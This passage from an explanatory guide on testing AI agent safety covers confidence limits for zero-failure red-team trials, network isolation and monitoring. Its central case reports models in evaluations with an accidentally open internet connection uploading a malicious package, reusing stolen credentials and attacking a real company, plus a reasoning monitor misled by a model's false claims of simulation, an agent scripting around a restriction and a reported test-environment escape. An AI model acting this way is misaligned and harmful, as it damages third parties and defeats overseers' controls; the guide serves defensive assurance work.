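which drops to 5% when p is about 0.0099. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. A convenient approximation for n trials without a failure is 3/n.

| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A rate just under 1% still allows almost ten leaks in 1,000 attempts, so this result can't establish a guarantee. Testing also requires many more attempts when failures are rare. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) considers using 520 test prompts to decide whether the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000 or half that. Seeing no failures multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.77, which is hardly any evidence against it.

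The calculation also requires independent trials. If the 300 trials are 30 variations on each of ten attacks, and the variations always succeed or fail together, the tester has only ten independent trials and an upper limit of 26%. Repeating one scripted call against a fixed firewall rule 300 times adds nothing after the first trial, because the rule gives the same answer every time. For ordinary code, testers learn more from trying different paths than from repeating the same one. The statistics are more useful for classifiers and model judges, whose answers vary from case to case.

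The limit applies only to the kinds of cases in the sample. A company that tests with English instructions on web pages has no figure for instructions hidden in a source file. Kaur adds that a measured failure rate reflects the whole test procedure, including how testers attack and score the results, so a weak defence can look good if the attack is also weak.

A few well-chosen trials can provide more evidence than thousands of poorly chosen ones. In one of Kaur's illustrations, an attack would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe system and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. A single failed attack then cuts the odds that the system is unsafe rather than acceptable to one-ninth of what they were. Testing with ordinary prompts for a harm that occurs once in 1,000 tries would take about 4,400 clean results to provide as much evidence. If an attack succeeds equally often against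 both systems, its failure provides no evidence. This is another reason to also run the firewall test with the firewall off. If a connection attempt always succeeds without the firewall and fails with it, that is strong evidence that the firewall blocks that particular path.

But a single confirmed leak disproves the guarantee, however many trials passed before it. The company then has to repair the layer or narrow the property.

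People who review drug trials face the same problem when a trial reports no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients took part, and for how long.

### Anthropic's cybersecurity tests

In 2026 Anthropic discovered that some of its safety tests had relied on a false assumption. It regularly measures how well its models can attack computer systems, using fictional companies in closed environments. The models run without the usual safeguards because the aim is to see what they can do. In the affected tests, the prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

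On 9 September, Anthropic published an assessment of four resulting incidents, involving seven test runs and four models. In the most serious, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public collection from which programmers install Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target.

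The form would list the property as the models being unable to affect real systems, and the enforcing layer as the test environment's network configuration. The entries for the maintainer and the test would be weak. Irregular, an outside partner, had built the environments. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the first report from July, blames a misunderstanding between the two companies and says that neither knew about the open internet connection. It concedes that validating every internet path before the tests began would have helped reveal the problem sooner. The earliest incident dates from January, about six months before Anthropic started looking.

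#### Why the other layers did not help

Anthropic admitted in August that it had largely been relying on one layer, the configuration of the environment. The model's own judgement, a possible second layer, also failed. Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but attacked anyway, partly because it treated being able to reach the company from the exercise network as a sign of permission. The failure of the network layer therefore also weakened the model as a safeguard.

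In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the models had received false information. By September it had concluded that the models also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run and made it clearer that the systems were real, the model usually continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Both explanations can be true, but the configuration error matters more for the guarantee, because Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

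A monitor that reads the model's reasoning could have failed for a related reason. When Anthropic later ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 record, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because it relied on the model's false statements that everything was simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%.

Anthropic first reviewed about 141,000 test runs and found three incidents, but the review missed a set of runs that also had internet access. That set contained a fourth incident, so the original count was accurate only for the runs reviewed. Staff came across the missed set in August while collecting records for METR, an outside organisation that was to investigate. A later search of about 481 million records found no further cases as severe.

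Anthropic now asks its partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation. It also wants prompts to say "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the instruction still applies if the connection turns out to be open. Verification can still miss unknown flaws. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment through one that no check of the settings would have revealed.

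### What practitioners do

Many people who build agents think important limits should be enforced outside the prompt. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people who build software engineering agents at 12 organisations between February and May, then surveyed 80 more. In the survey, 80.8% rated it effective to enforce high-risk limits below the prompt, for example by intercepting tool calls, restricting permissions or using a sandbox.

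That figure measures opinion, and the interviews suggest that practice lags behind it. One interviewee said that everyone knows the risks but "for efficiency, we run with our eyes closed". Another described an agent that spent nearly an hour writing scripts until it found a way around a restriction on broadcasting messages.

Eighteen of the 20 interviewees said they had no reliable way to tell whether their agent's work was good. One got different scores from two runs of the same model and framework and couldn't tell whether a failure was due to chance or a design flaw. Running a full evaluation after every code change was too expensive. Tests with a scripted model avoid both problems, but they check only the layers around the model.

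Fifteen of the 20 interviewees worked at large technology companies, and 55 of the 80 survey answers came through Prolific, a platform that recruits study participants. All the answers are participants' accounts of their own products. The study is better evidence of which problems occur than of how common they are.

Hu Wei's study of 70 agent projects looked at their code and technical documents instead.

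| Isolation | Share of projects | Audit records | Share of projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | None | 40% |
| Separate process | 45% | Basic logs | 35% |
| Container | 31% | Structured records | 20% |
| WebAssembly sandbox | 7% | Tamper-evident records | 5% |

Sixty-two percent of the projects had no isolation stronger than a separate process, which does not by itself stop a program from using the network. Three quarters had basic logs or none, so their users would struggle to find out afterwards what an agent had sent and who had approved it.

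These shares describe projects on a list that Hu Wei finalized on 23 March 2026. Nearly all are open source, and some will have changed since. AI agents helped to read the code, and human reviewers rechecked 15 of the projects and agreed with 94% of the original entries. The paper also reports that 89% of projects combine container isolation with structured safety rules, which can't be right as printed because only 31% have container isolation at all. The simple shares in the table are more trustworthy than the paper's claims about which features occur together.

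### Changes that reopen the question

A guarantee describes the deployment as it was when it was tested. Hsu and colleagues sort later changes into those that void a claim, those that require a partial retest and those that have no effect. To use this scheme, the company has to know how it would learn of each change.

| Change | What it could break | How it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol revision | A server may need new connections; since MCP's July 2026 revision, servers that use a model are expected to contact a provider directly | A new version number in requests; refused connections in the firewall's log |
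| Framework or editor release | Approval may work differently, or a new helper program may run outside the virtual machine | A new version number; changed settings; different results from the probes of approval, cancel and timeout |
| New extension or MCP server | Someone may add a site to the proxy's list so that it works | A changed list of tools; a request for an exception |
| New model | It may find a flaw that earlier models missed | A new model name in the provider's replies, or only a change in behaviour |
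| New credential | A second way to send mail | A sent message that is missing from the sending program's log |
| New provider feature or terms | A tool on the provider's servers may contact outside sites, or the provider may keep prompts for longer | A notice to the account's owner, or a search that reaches the test server |
| Edit to the firewall or proxy | Any part of the guarantee | The marker arrives at the test server |

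After an edit to the firewall, the company cannot claim the guarantee until the connection tests pass again. A new framework release usually needs only a partial retest, because the guarantee does not rely on the framework's approval controls.

In principle, changing the model doesn't affect the guarantee, which is supposed to hold whatever the model outputs. But the guarantee assumes that the isolation software has no usable flaw, and that assumption becomes less reliable as models get better at finding flaws. The company should therefore repeat the escape attempts with the new model. It should also remeasure the miss rate of any classifier or model judge in the stack, because the existing figure came from tests with the old model.

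An agent's behavior can change without any action by the company. Interviewees told Lyu and colleagues that a provider's update could change how their agent planned and used tools, even when they had left their own code, prompts and tools alone. If the provider offers a fixed model version, the company can request it and check the version name in each reply. Otherwise, the first sign of an update may be a change in the logs, such as a sudden increase in refused connections. Those refusals show that the firewall is working and that the agent has started trying something new.

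Because of such changes, the company can't wait for an announcement before retesting. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (2026) proposes running checks on a schedule as well as after known changes, and sending the results to a responsible owner. For this deployment, a script could try to send the marker to the test server every night and alert the administrator if the marker arrives. The administrator should also get an alert if the script doesn't run. Once a month, someone should open the firewall on the copy to confirm that the first alert still works.
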